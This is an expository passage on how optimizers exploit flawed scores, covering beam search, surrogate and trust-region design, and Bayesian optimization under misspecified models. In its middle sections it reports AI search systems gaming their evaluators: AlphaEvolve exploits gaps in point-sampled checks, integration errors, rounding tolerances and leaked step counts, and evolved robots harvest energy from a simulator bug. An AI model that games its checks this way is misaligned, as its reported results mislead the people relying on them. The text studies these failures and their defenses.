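For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. Long translations are at a disadvantage because every word reduces the probability. If a model gives each of 20 words a probability of 60%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rank higher. Beam search avoided empty translations only because it failed to find the most probable translation.

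The scores were much more reliable for comparing translations of the same length. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the complete search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They could run this test on roughly half of the sentences.

Later work showed that better training alone would not necessarily solve the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a model trained on abstracts of scientific papers. Suppose a paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a tiny share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable output if that share exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Even a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would then rank a bad text highest, although random sampling would almost never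 produce one. The flaw comes from using probability as a measure of quality, since the model's probabilities are correct.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran complete searches on larger language models. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model, but for only 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions. Fixing the length helped, as it did in translation. In a smaller translation model, the most probable outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent and relevant if that length was sufficient.

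Translation programs still use narrow searches. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that keeping five partial translations consistently gave better results than random sampling. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) found that the best number varied between languages. They tried no more than seven because earlier studies had found very wide searches ineffective, so their results do not show whether newer translation models still deteriorate as badly with wider searches.

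For reasoning problems, the effect of a wider search depends heavily on the score. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, had three small language models answer 5,975 questions step by step. When the search kept the four steps with the best scores instead of following a single line of reasoning, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Scored by the model's own confidence | Scored by a model trained to judge reasoning |
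|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Dalal and colleagues explain this in much the same way that Jia and colleagues explained failed plans. They compare the correct step's true advantage, Δ, with the typical size of the scoring errors, σ. Assuming the errors are independent and normal with the same typical size, they predict that search will help up to about 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²) candidates, which is 16 when Δ is 2.33σ.

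The model explains why a more accurate score supports a wider search, but not why selection would do worse than no selection. With errors of that kind, the highest-scoring step would still be at least as good, on average, as a random one. The losses suggest that a model's confidence favors some kinds of wrong step, perhaps fluent ones. (Llama's loss is also uncertain, since its result at that width had a standard error of 3.4 points.)

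### Checks with gaps between the points

Numerical checks also cut calculations short, because a computer can test only some of the infinitely many points at which a mathematical condition may have to hold. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches hard for results that score well on such checks. It uses a language model to rewrite programs that search for mathematical constructions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results, and the system keeps modifying the programs that score best.

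Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved several records but also found loopholes in the evaluators. For example, some evaluators tested whether a function was positive only at separate points, although the problem required it to be positive everywhere, and AlphaEvolve found constructions that passed the test but failed the requirement elsewhere.

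A function can pass an approximate check and still violate the requirement at almost every point. Suppose f(x) must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at all 101 test points. It is negative everywhere else and reaches −1 halfway between test points. A finer grid with a spacing of 0.001 would catch this function but not −sin²(1000πx).

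A bound on the function's slope lets the evaluator rule out negative values between test points. If the slope never exceeds L in absolute value and the test points are a distance h apart, every x is within h/2 of a test point, so the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value there. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point will therefore never accept a function that is negative somewhere. With a slope of at most 10 and a spacing of 0.01, the required value is 0.05. The evaluator will also reject some valid functions.

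Numerical integration leaves the same kind of gap. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator approximated its integrals. AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got "impossibly high scores." They write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which had worked well on similar problems. The integrals of these functions reduce to finite sums, so a search cannot exploit errors between sampled points.

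Tolerances for rounding error create further loopholes. One problem is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, a coauthor, explains in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they matched to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners so close together that their distances were indistinguishable. The redesigned evaluator divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding corners made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons with three equidistant corners for each corner, but none with four.

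The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's movement as a list of positions, so a shape could fit at every listed position and still pass through a wall in between. Georgiev and colleagues designed an evaluator that counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the optimal sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, larger than two earlier candidates with volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77. The best estimate of the new sofa's volume is 1.84, about 0.03 above the proven minimum.

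### A floor that gives away energy

Physics simulators calculate positions and forces at short intervals, so a moving body can do something impossible between calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects cases in which evolved designs exploited errors like this. In one, Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving simulated soft robots to move quickly. Some robots sank into the floor between time steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out, which gave them extra energy.

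A simulator can add energy to a collision by detecting it late. Suppose a 1-kilogram body hits the floor at 2 meters per second, and the simulator updates every hundredth of a second. The body can sink up to 2 centimeters before the simulator detects the contact, and nothing slows it over that distance as a real floor would. If the simulator then pushes back like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, it can add as much as 2 joules, which doubles the body's kinetic energy. Halving the time step cuts this maximum to a quarter. An engineer who drops one ball might never notice the error, but a search that rewards speed will favor any design that collects the added energy repeatedly.

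### Exact checkers

Some checks are exact. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. The squared distances between grid points are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding and test every triple. The previous best known arrangement had 110 points. AlphaEvolve found one with 112 after a few days and some advice about the likely shape of the solution. When the score is exact, a longer search can waste time, but it cannot select an option whose score is too high.

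A formal proof checker extends this to claims about infinitely many cases. The checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so it doesn't need sample points or tolerances. Georgiev and colleagues used it on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and the evaluator tested it for many prime numbers. Another AI system, Deep Think, then derived a proof and a formula for the size of the sets, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. This worked in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

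Testing many cases exactly gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a number that would reliably fall during a procedure for smoothing out the singular points of geometric shapes. Such a number would show that the procedure always ends. In early runs, AlphaEvolve exploited data that revealed how many steps had passed. After Bérczi removed that loophole, it found a formula that worked on all 71 test cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. A new formula worked on an expanded set of 100 cases, but it is still only conjectured to work in general.

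Exact checkers are often poor guides for a search because they only accept or reject. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues had more success scoring how far each pair was from touching than counting the pairs that touched, because the distance score rewarded small improvements.

A developer can search with an approximate score and accept a result only after an exact check. AlphaEvolve set its record for spheres in 11 dimensions this way. The problem is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one so that all touch it and none overlap. The approximate score was the sum of the overlaps, which AlphaEvolve brought close to zero for 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The remaining overlaps were so small that a mathematical argument could show that a nearby arrangement has none.

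## Trust regions and occasional true evaluations

An agent that can afford a few true evaluations can use them during the search as well as at the end. Engineers do this when they design a product whose performance they can simulate accurately but slowly. The usual method, *surrogate-based design optimization*, has five steps:

1. Simulate a few dozen designs spread across the range of interest.
2. Fit a surrogate to the results.
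3. Search for the design that the surrogate rates best.
4. Simulate that design, which is a true evaluation.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

Chemical engineers use surrogate-based optimization for reactors, heat exchangers and production schedules, according to Neufang, Pajak and colleagues (2024) in *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering*. Many engineers have stopped at step 4. In *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998) criticize this one-shot approach because it leaves the engineer with no plan if the final simulation is disappointing.

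In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) followed all five steps to design a power module, a component that switches current in electric vehicles. Yeh varied the thicknesses of three layers and the choice of ceramic, aiming for low warping, stress in the ceramic and strain in the solder. Each simulation took about 2.9 hours, so the first 60 took about a week. Yeh fitted surrogates to 48 of these simulations, tested them on the other 12, and then simulated 13 of the designs that the searches found.

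The warping predictions were accurate to about 1%, and the best new design warped 4.8% less than any of the original 60. But the designs with the lowest predicted stress, about 9.6 megapascals, actually had about 13, more than the 10.6 of one original design. Most of the designs the searches selected had at least one layer close to its minimum or maximum thickness, where Yeh had the least data.

The 12 test designs gave some warning of this, since the surrogates explained about 99% of the variation in warping but only about 31% of the variation in stress. Engineers cannot count on such a warning. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on components for millimeter-wave chips, describes an "optimization illusion" in which a surrogate predicts held-out data well but its best design fails a full simulation.

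After Yeh twice added new simulations to the data and refitted the surrogate, its error at the lowest-stress designs fell from 26% to about 10%. But none of the new designs had less stress than the best of the original 60. In the last round, the lowest stress the searches found on the surrogate was about 11.6 megapascals, so the surrogate apparently overestimated the stress in a design that Yeh had already simulated at 10.6 megapascals.

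The loop corrects overrated designs much more reliably than underrated ones, because the engineer simulates the design that the surrogate ranks first. If that design is overrated, the simulation reveals the mistake, but the search may never go near a design that the surrogate underrates.

Torczon and Trosset (1998), in *Using Approximations to Accelerate Engineering Design Optimization*, give an example of each. The first minimizes e^(−2x) sin(10πx) for x between 0 and 0.5, where the lowest value is about −0.74. After four evaluations, the surrogate is a cubic that falls to about −20.9 at x = 0.5, far from the data, although the true value there is 0. Evaluating that point removes the error, and the eighth evaluation finds the minimum. In the second, the loop settles in a valley at x = 0 and misses a deeper one at x = 1.3 because none of the initial data came from the deeper valley.

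### Why refitting can stall

*A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) shows that the loop can also stop at a point that is not even a local optimum. One cause is misspecification, as when the surrogate is too simple for the function. Jones fits a quadratic, a curve with a single valley, to a function with two valleys, and the lowest point of the quadratic is not close to either of them. Evaluating that point barely changes the curve, so the next round picks nearly the same point again.

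A more flexible surrogate passes through every evaluated point. It becomes accurate if the evaluations fill the whole range, but the loop evaluates only the points that the surrogate rates best. Suppose V is x(2 − x)² for x between 0 and 2, and the agent wants the highest value. It has evaluated V at 0, 1 and 2 and got 0, 1 and 0. The quadratic through these points is x(2 − x), which peaks at x = 1 with a value of 1. The agent has already evaluated V there, so doing it again changes nothing. But V is falling at x = 1. It peaks at x = 2/3 with a value of about 1.19, where the surrogate gives only 0.89. The agent has no disappointment, because its estimate at x = 1 is exactly right, but its regret is about 0.19, and more rounds of the same loop will not reduce it.

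In practice, the surrogate's best point will seldom exactly match a point the agent has already evaluated. If it is slightly to one side, evaluating it reveals the slope and the search moves on. But Jones points out that a natural stopping rule is to stop when the surrogate's best point is very close to an evaluated point, and that rule would end the search in the wrong place.

The agent can avoid this by checking the slope before it stops. In the example, an evaluation at x = 0.9 returns 1.089, which is already better than 1, and a cubic through all four points reproduces V exactly. With other functions, the corrected surrogate can send the agent in the right direction but past the optimum, to a worse point. Jones's remedy is to limit the step length with a trust region.

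### The trust-region algorithm

Trust-region methods are the most widely used of the methods that fit a model because V's slopes are unavailable, according to *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* (2026). The classical algorithm uses a quadratic surrogate. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues extended it to surrogates of almost any form in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998). The agent starts with a radius r and a point x whose true value it knows.

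1. Build a surrogate U with the same value and slope as V at x.
2. Search for the highest value of U within a distance r of x, and call that point y.
3. Make a true evaluation at y.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement:

   ratio = [V(y) − V(x)] / [U(y) − U(x)].

5. Move to y if V(y) is higher than V(x). Otherwise, stay at x.
6. Adjust the radius according to the ratio, and return to step 1.

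The ratio measures disappointment. Since U and V are equal at x, dividing the disappointment at y by the predicted improvement and subtracting the result from 1 gives the ratio. A ratio of 1 means no disappointment, and a negative ratio means the step made the true objective worse.

Alexandrov and colleagues reduce the radius if the ratio is below about 0.10 and increase it if the ratio is above about 0.75. They do not reduce it when the improvement is much larger than predicted, because an error in that direction does the agent no harm. Dakota's *Surrogate-Based Local Minimization*, part of the manual for design software from Sandia National Laboratories, gives a slightly more cautious set of rules:

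| Ratio | Step | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | Reject | Halve |
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | Accept | Halve |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Accept | Keep |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | Accept | Double |
| Above 1.25 | Accept | Keep |

The agent moves only when V rises, so running the algorithm for longer can never lower the true value of its current point. This rules out the kind of reversal that occurred with the planners on the Wall task.

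### The tangent line as a surrogate

Suppose V is x e^(−x) for x from 0 to 10. It rises from 0 to a peak of 0.368 at x = 1, then falls toward zero. The surrogate U is the tangent, the straight line with the same value and slope as V at the current point. At x = 0 the tangent is U = x. An agent that searched the whole range would pick x = 10, where U is 10 but V is 0.0005.

With a radius of 0.5, the agent goes to x = 0.5 instead. The predicted improvement is 0.5 and the actual improvement is 0.303, a ratio of 0.61, so the agent keeps the radius. The tangent at 0.5 is less steep and predicts a further gain of 0.152 at x = 1. The actual gain is 0.065, a ratio of 0.43. The tangent is flat at x = 1, the maximum, so the agent stops there after two true evaluations.

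An agent seldom knows a good radius in advance. If it starts with a radius of 10 and follows Dakota's rules, its first six evaluations go as follows:

| Current x | Radius | New x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | Accept, halve radius |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 16 | Accept, keep radius |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.135 | −0.034 | −0.25 | Reject, halve radius |
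| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.067 | 0.172 | 2.5 | Accept, keep radius |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.308 | −0.205 | −0.67 | Reject, halve radius |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.99 | Accept, double radius |

The agent ends up at x = 1.25, where V is 0.358, within 3% of the maximum. The bad initial radius has added only a few evaluations. But the agent recovers only if it keeps going when the slope is small. At x = 10, V changes by only 0.0004 per unit, so an agent that treated any slope below 0.001 as flat would have stopped there.

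### What the convergence proof requires

When the surrogate matches the true objective's value and slope at the current point, its error shrinks faster than the predicted improvement as the radius gets smaller. At a distance s, the error is at most Cs²/2, where C is the largest difference between the second derivatives of U and V. If the surrogate is a tangent with slope g, the predicted improvement is gs, so the ratio of actual to predicted improvement differs from 1 by at most Cs/(2g). In the first step of the example, C is 2, g is 1 and s is 0.5, so the ratio had to be at least 0.5, and it was 0.61. Unless the slope is zero, a small enough radius brings the ratio close to 1, however large C is.

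If the surrogate's slope differs from V's, a smaller radius may not help. Where V rises to the right and the surrogate rises to the left, even the shortest step the surrogate favors lowers V. The agent would keep rejecting steps and reducing the radius until it got stuck at a point that is not an optimum.

An engineer with a fast, coarse simulation can adjust it to match the full simulation at the current design. If the coarse simulation gives 8 there and the full one gives 10, the engineer multiplies the coarse results by 1.25. Letting that factor change linearly with the design makes the slopes match there too.

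Alexandrov and colleagues also require V to be smooth and bounded above. The surrogates' second derivatives must stay within a fixed bound, and each search must achieve at least a fixed fraction of the gain a simple uphill step would offer. Under these conditions, the slope of V at the agent's successive positions comes arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the starting point.

Mathematicians call this global convergence because it holds from any starting point, but it guarantees only a *stationary point*, where V is level in every direction. That might be the highest peak, a lower peak or a level stretch partway up a slope. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that an agent can be sure of finding the best point of any continuous function only if it keeps sampling until its evaluations come arbitrarily close to every point in the range. It is more practical to evaluate some points in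 unexplored regions, which Gaussian-process surrogates can help identify.

The proof also requires the slope of V, which many simulations do not provide. *A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps* (Gratton and Vicente, 2012) uses a weaker condition called *full linearity*. Everywhere in the trust region, the surrogate's value must be within a constant times r² of V's value, and its slope must be within a constant times r of V's slope. An agent can meet this condition by fitting a simple surrogate to well-spaced points nearby. When a prediction fails, the radius may be too large or the surrogate may be badly fitted. The agent therefore reduces the radius only if the surrogate is fully linear, and otherwise evaluates more points to make it so.

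### The surrogate management framework

A trust region limits how far the agent can move. Dennis and Torczon, in *Managing Approximation Models in Optimization*, also let the agent vary how much it optimizes the surrogate, for example by limiting the number of search steps. If V fails to improve, the agent rejects the new point, gets a more accurate surrogate and optimizes it less in the next round. If V improves by more than half the predicted amount, the agent can optimize more or switch to a surrogate that takes less computation.

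The tangent line at x = 0 shows why less optimization can help. Suppose the agent climbs it in steps of 0.5:

| Steps taken | Estimate | True value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.205 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

The true value falls after the second step, so this is a reversal. Whether the agent notices depends on its thresholds. With Dennis and Torczon's threshold, it would cut back only if the ratio is 0.0001 or less, so it would cut back from 20 steps but consider the result of 10 satisfactory. With Dakota's threshold of 0.25, it would cut back from 5 steps too.

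With several variables, the agent cannot safely cut back by moving only partway along a straight line to the rejected point. Alexandrov and colleagues explain that the search may have changed direction, so the straight line might lead downhill from the start. The agent has to search again with a smaller radius or return to an earlier point on the search path.

Booker and colleagues named the surrogate management framework and gave a guarantee for it that holds however bad the surrogate is. They lay a grid over the possible designs. In the *search* step, the agent can use the surrogate in any way to choose grid points for true evaluation, and it moves if one of them improves V. If the search fails, the agent *polls*, evaluating the grid points on either side of its current position in each variable until one improves V. If none does, it halves the grid spacing.

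If V is smooth, polling alone brings the agent arbitrarily close to a stationary point, even if a bad surrogate wastes evaluations. In the example where V was x(2 − x)², polling with a spacing of 0.1 would have tested x = 0.9 and ended the stall.

The drawback is that polling can require many simulations. Booker and colleagues used the framework to reduce vibration in a helicopter rotor blade with 31 design variables, where a complete poll took up to 62 simulations. At about 20 minutes per simulation, that is about 21 hours on one machine, and a more detailed simulation could take days. In some runs, 60% of the attempts produced no result. In the search step, the program scored 29,800 grid points on the surrogate and simulated the best three in turn until one improved on the current design. It found a blade with less vibration than those found by a genetic algorithm or a grid-based search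 without a surrogate, and it needed far fewer simulations.

A trust-region program found the best blade, partly by accident. The variables differed in size by up to ten orders of magnitude, and the trust region was too small for the largest ones to change much. Those variables turned out to have little effect on vibration, so the program was effectively solving a problem with fewer variables.

Checking each step matters even more when the surrogate is a neural network. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, found that a network's error does not disappear as the region shrinks, so the network fails the slope condition. A method that estimates slopes from small differences in V solved 67 of 117 test problems to high accuracy. It solved 65 when the network's slopes replaced those estimates, and 84 when the network only proposed extra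 steps, which the method accepted only if they improved V.

That gain depended on starting with a weak method. The same network lowered the score of a stronger trust-region method from 88 to 86, though true evaluations kept it from doing more harm. An established program that uses no network solved 103.

### When the method works

The method needs enough true evaluations to correct the surrogate and test the slope, but some agents can't make any. The number required usually grows with the number of variables. Neufang and colleagues note that engineers generally stop when they reach a set number of evaluations or run out of time, because convergence is hard to ensure. The guarantees apply to an agent that can continue indefinitely, so they don't establish how good the design will be when the budget runs out.

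Engineers can also confine a search to regions where they have reason to trust the surrogate. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) accepts a design only if the surrogate is valid at every operating condition that the design's maneuvers would reach. This check adds almost no computation, but it depends on a separate measure of where the surrogate is valid, whereas the ratio in a trust-region method tests the prediction itself.

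The agent must also be able to undo its mistakes. An engineer can easily reject a bad rotor blade in a simulation, because it hurts nobody and the previous design is still available. If the only way to evaluate an option is to carry it out, the agent may not be able to go back. In the run that began with a radius of 10, the agent recovered because it could leave x = 10. If that move had been permanent, the agent would have been stuck with a value of 0.0005. The starting radius therefore matters much more when steps are irreversible, and there are no earlier steps whose ratios could show that the first one is safe.

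Finally, the evaluation has to measure V accurately. When Yeh repeated four simulations with a finer grid, the stress changed by as much as 16%, rising in some and falling in others. This is more than the 10% error that remained after refitting, so nobody can tell how much of that error came from the surrogate and how much from the simulation. An agent that checks its steps with a flawed simulation can still exploit the simulation's errors, as the soft robots did when they gained energy from the floor.

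Random noise causes a similar problem. If the predicted improvement is 0.01 and repeated evaluations of the same point vary by 0.05, the ratio is almost useless for judging the surrogate. The agent will also tend to accept points whose evaluations came out well by chance, which is the optimizer's curse again. It can average several evaluations of each point, but then every check requires more evaluations. On an inventory problem with random simulation results, Bian and Xie found that repairing how the method accepted steps lowered costs by 10.40 units, while adding the neural network did not lower them.

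## Bayesian optimization with a wrong model

A trust region keeps the agent close to options it has already evaluated, so the agent can miss a better option far away. *Bayesian optimization* searches the whole range instead. The agent fits a surrogate that estimates each option's value and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses both to choose what to evaluate next. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of finding the warmest place in a building by switching on one sensor at a time, when each reading uses battery power.

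The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. Before any evaluations, it treats the value of each option as normally distributed, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A function called the *kernel* gives the correlation between the values of any two options, which is near 1 for similar options and near 0 for very different ones. Suppose the agent evaluates one option without noise and finds a value of y. At another option, whose correlation with the first is k, the surrogate then gives

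mean = k × y, and standard deviation = √(1 − k²).

With more evaluations, the formulas need matrices but follow the same logic.

For example, let the options be points on a line, and let the kernel be e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. The agent evaluates the point 0 and finds a value of 2. The last column gives the mean plus two standard deviations.

| Distance from 0 | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
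|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 2.71 |
| 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

An agent that always picked the highest mean would keep evaluating 0, which is the kind of stall that Jones described. Srinivas and colleagues analyze a rule called GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), which picks the option with the highest value of

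mean + β × standard deviation.

With β at 2, the agent next evaluates a point about 0.83 away from 0. The point is close enough that the agent expects a good value there, and far enough away to be informative.

### Why optimism corrects itself

GP-UCB can rank options by an upper bound because the agent evaluates the true objective after every choice. If the chosen option is overrated, the evaluation lowers its upper bound and the agent moves on to another option. For a single unchecked choice, ranking by an upper bound would be a bad method, because it favors options the agent knows little about. An agent that cannot check its choices has reason to rank by a lower bound instead.

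Optimism also helps the agent find options that the model underrates. If every true value lies within β standard deviations of its predicted mean, the best option's upper bound never falls below its true value. The upper bounds of inferior options fall toward their own, lower values as the agent evaluates them, so the best option eventually has the highest upper bound.

The same assumption limits what each choice can cost. Let A be the option the agent picks, B the best one, and σ(A) the standard deviation at A. Since A has the highest upper bound,

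V(B) ≤ upper bound of B ≤ upper bound of A ≤ V(A) + 2βσ(A),

so the regret is at most 2βσ(A). The agent can lose a lot only by choosing an option it is very uncertain about, and evaluating that option reduces the uncertainty.

*Cumulative regret* is the sum of the regrets over T rounds, with one evaluation per round. It depends on how quickly evaluations reduce uncertainty, which researchers measure by the *maximum information gain*, γ. This is the most that T evaluations could reveal about V if the model were right. It equals the largest possible sum, over the T evaluations, of

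½ ln(1 + σ²/λ),

where σ is the standard deviation at an option just before the agent evaluates it, and λ is the variance of the noise. Take λ to be 1 and T to be 10,000. If there is only one option, γ is about 4.6. If there are 10,000 unrelated options, it is about 3,466. A kernel that assumes V is very smooth keeps γ low, because each evaluation also reveals a lot about neighboring options.

When the intervals are valid, cumulative regret is at most of order β√(γT), so regret per round tends to zero if γ grows slowly enough. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that GP-UCB's cumulative regret grows only about as fast as √T if V was drawn from a sufficiently smooth Gaussian process of a common type. At that rate, running 100 times as many rounds cuts regret per round to a tenth.

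### When the intervals exclude the truth

The surrogate's standard deviation depends on where the agent has evaluated V but not on the observed values y, so a surprising result does not widen the intervals unless the agent also changes the kernel. If the kernel is wrong, the intervals can shrink around wrong values.

Suppose V is zero at the points 0 and 1 but has a narrow peak worth 1 halfway between them. The kernel in the example assumes that V changes slowly, so after the agent has evaluated both points, the surrogate gives the midpoint a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, for an upper bound of 0.35. Suppose the agent has also found an option far away worth 0.5, the highest value outside the peak. If β stays at 2, the agent will never evaluate the midpoint. Once it settles on the 0.5 option, it gets 0.5 less than the peak would give in every round, and it sees no sign of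 the error because the option is worth what the surrogate predicts.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that methods that learn fast when their model is right cannot always avoid this kind of failure when it is wrong. In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's payoff. The paper studies linear models, in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. It measures performance by cumulative regret, the total expected payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. If a method's regret over T choices is of order √T whenever the model is right, then its regret must be proportional to T in some problem where the model is wrong about just one option.

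The proof starts from a problem that fits the model and has about √T inferior options. To keep its regret near √T, the method can try these options only about √T times in total. With 10,000 rounds, that means roughly 100 tries shared among 100 options, so at least one option gets only a few. The proof then changes that option's value to make it the best. There is a real chance that the method gets the same results as before, in which case it still rarely tries the option.

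Ghosh and colleagues propose testing the model first. The agent evaluates a few options, predicts the value of one more from its features, and ignores the features from then on if the prediction fails. This works when the model is wrong about most options, but not when it is wrong about only one, since the test will probably miss that option.

### Widening the intervals

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume a limit on how wrong the model can be. They assume that some function f with complexity at most B lies within ε of V at every option. Complexity is how sharply a function varies, as measured by the kernel. For many common kernels, any continuous V meets this condition for any ε above zero if B is large enough, so the agent can assume a smaller ε by allowing a more complex f.

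They show where the usual proof for GP-UCB breaks down. The agent learns from evaluations of V, each of which can differ from f by up to ε. After t rounds, these differences can shift the posterior mean at any option by up to ε√(t/λ) times the posterior standard deviation there. Evaluating an option shrinks its standard deviation, but the standard deviation at the best option may not shrink if the agent does not evaluate it. This gap in the proof does not show that GP-UCB always fails.

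Their remedy, enlarged confidence GP-UCB, adds the possible shift to the interval. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

mean + (β + ε√(t/λ)) × standard deviation.

The factor √t is there because systematic error, unlike random noise, does not average out over many evaluations. Suppose λ is 1, β is 2, ε is 0.01, and the agent keeps evaluating a single option. After 10,000 evaluations the standard deviation is 0.01, so the ordinary margin is 0.02 and the added margin is 0.01. After a million evaluations the ordinary margin is 0.002, but the added margin is still 0.01.

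The enlarged interval covers f but not necessarily V, so the agent can still settle on the wrong option. Suppose the model assumes that option 2 is worth exactly twice as much as option 1, as in one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, but option 1 is actually worth 1.5 and option 2 is worth 1. However wide the intervals are, the upper bound of option 2 is always twice that of option 1, so the agent always picks option 2 and loses 0.5 per round. The model comes closest to the truth when it values the options at 0.83 and 1.67, which makes its error ε 0.67, larger than the loss per round.

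### What a wrong model costs

Bogunovic and Krause prove that the cumulative regret of the enlarged rule is, with high probability, at most of order

B√(γT) + γ√T + εT√γ.

The terms with √T in the regret bound come from learning and would be there even if the model were right. Misspecification adds the term εT√γ.

They also prove that no method can avoid a loss of order εT in general. Suppose V is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it is ε. The model can represent the zero function, which is within ε of V. An agent has practically no chance of finding that one point among infinitely many, so it sees only zeros and loses ε in every round.

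With ε at 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the unavoidable regret is of order 100. If γ is 25, the upper bound is √25 = 5 times that, or 500. This table shows each regret term divided by the number of rounds, leaving out constants and holding B at 1 and γ at 25, though in practice γ would grow slowly.

| Rounds | Learning | Misspecification, upper bound | Misspecification, unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
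| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The loss from learning shrinks as data accumulates, but the loss from misspecification persists because more data doesn't expand the set of functions the model can represent. At 10,000 rounds, the loss from learning is still six times as large as the loss from misspecification, so an engineer who can run only a few hundred simulations may never notice a misspecification error of this size.

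If the agent already knew f and ranked options by it, it would lose at most 2ε per round. The extra factor of √γ arises because the agent has to learn f from evaluations that do not quite fit it, and small errors at the points it evaluates can lead to larger errors elsewhere. Suppose the agent draws a straight line through two points one unit apart, and the line is 0.01 too low at the first and 0.01 too high at the second. Nine units past the second point, the line is 0.19 too high.

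*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) avoids this growth by fitting many local surrogates. The agent starts with one box that contains every option. Once a box contains enough evaluations, the agent splits it into smaller boxes and fits a separate surrogate in each, so an error in one box cannot spread to the others. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this lowers the bound to √(γT) + εT for kernels meeting certain conditions, including the widely used Matérn family. In the example with 10,000 rounds, the bound falls from 3,500 to 600. Maran and Szepesvári note that no method can remove the factor of √γ for every kernel, and theirs still requires ε as an input.

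Other recent work extends the original analysis, but the regret bounds still include a penalty for model error in every round. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) covers Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a random function from the surrogate and evaluates the option that is best under that function. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) applies the idea to a surrogate that uses context supplied by a language model. Its regret bound includes a term equal to 2T times a certified limit on the model's error, which the user has to supply.

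### When the agent does not know ε

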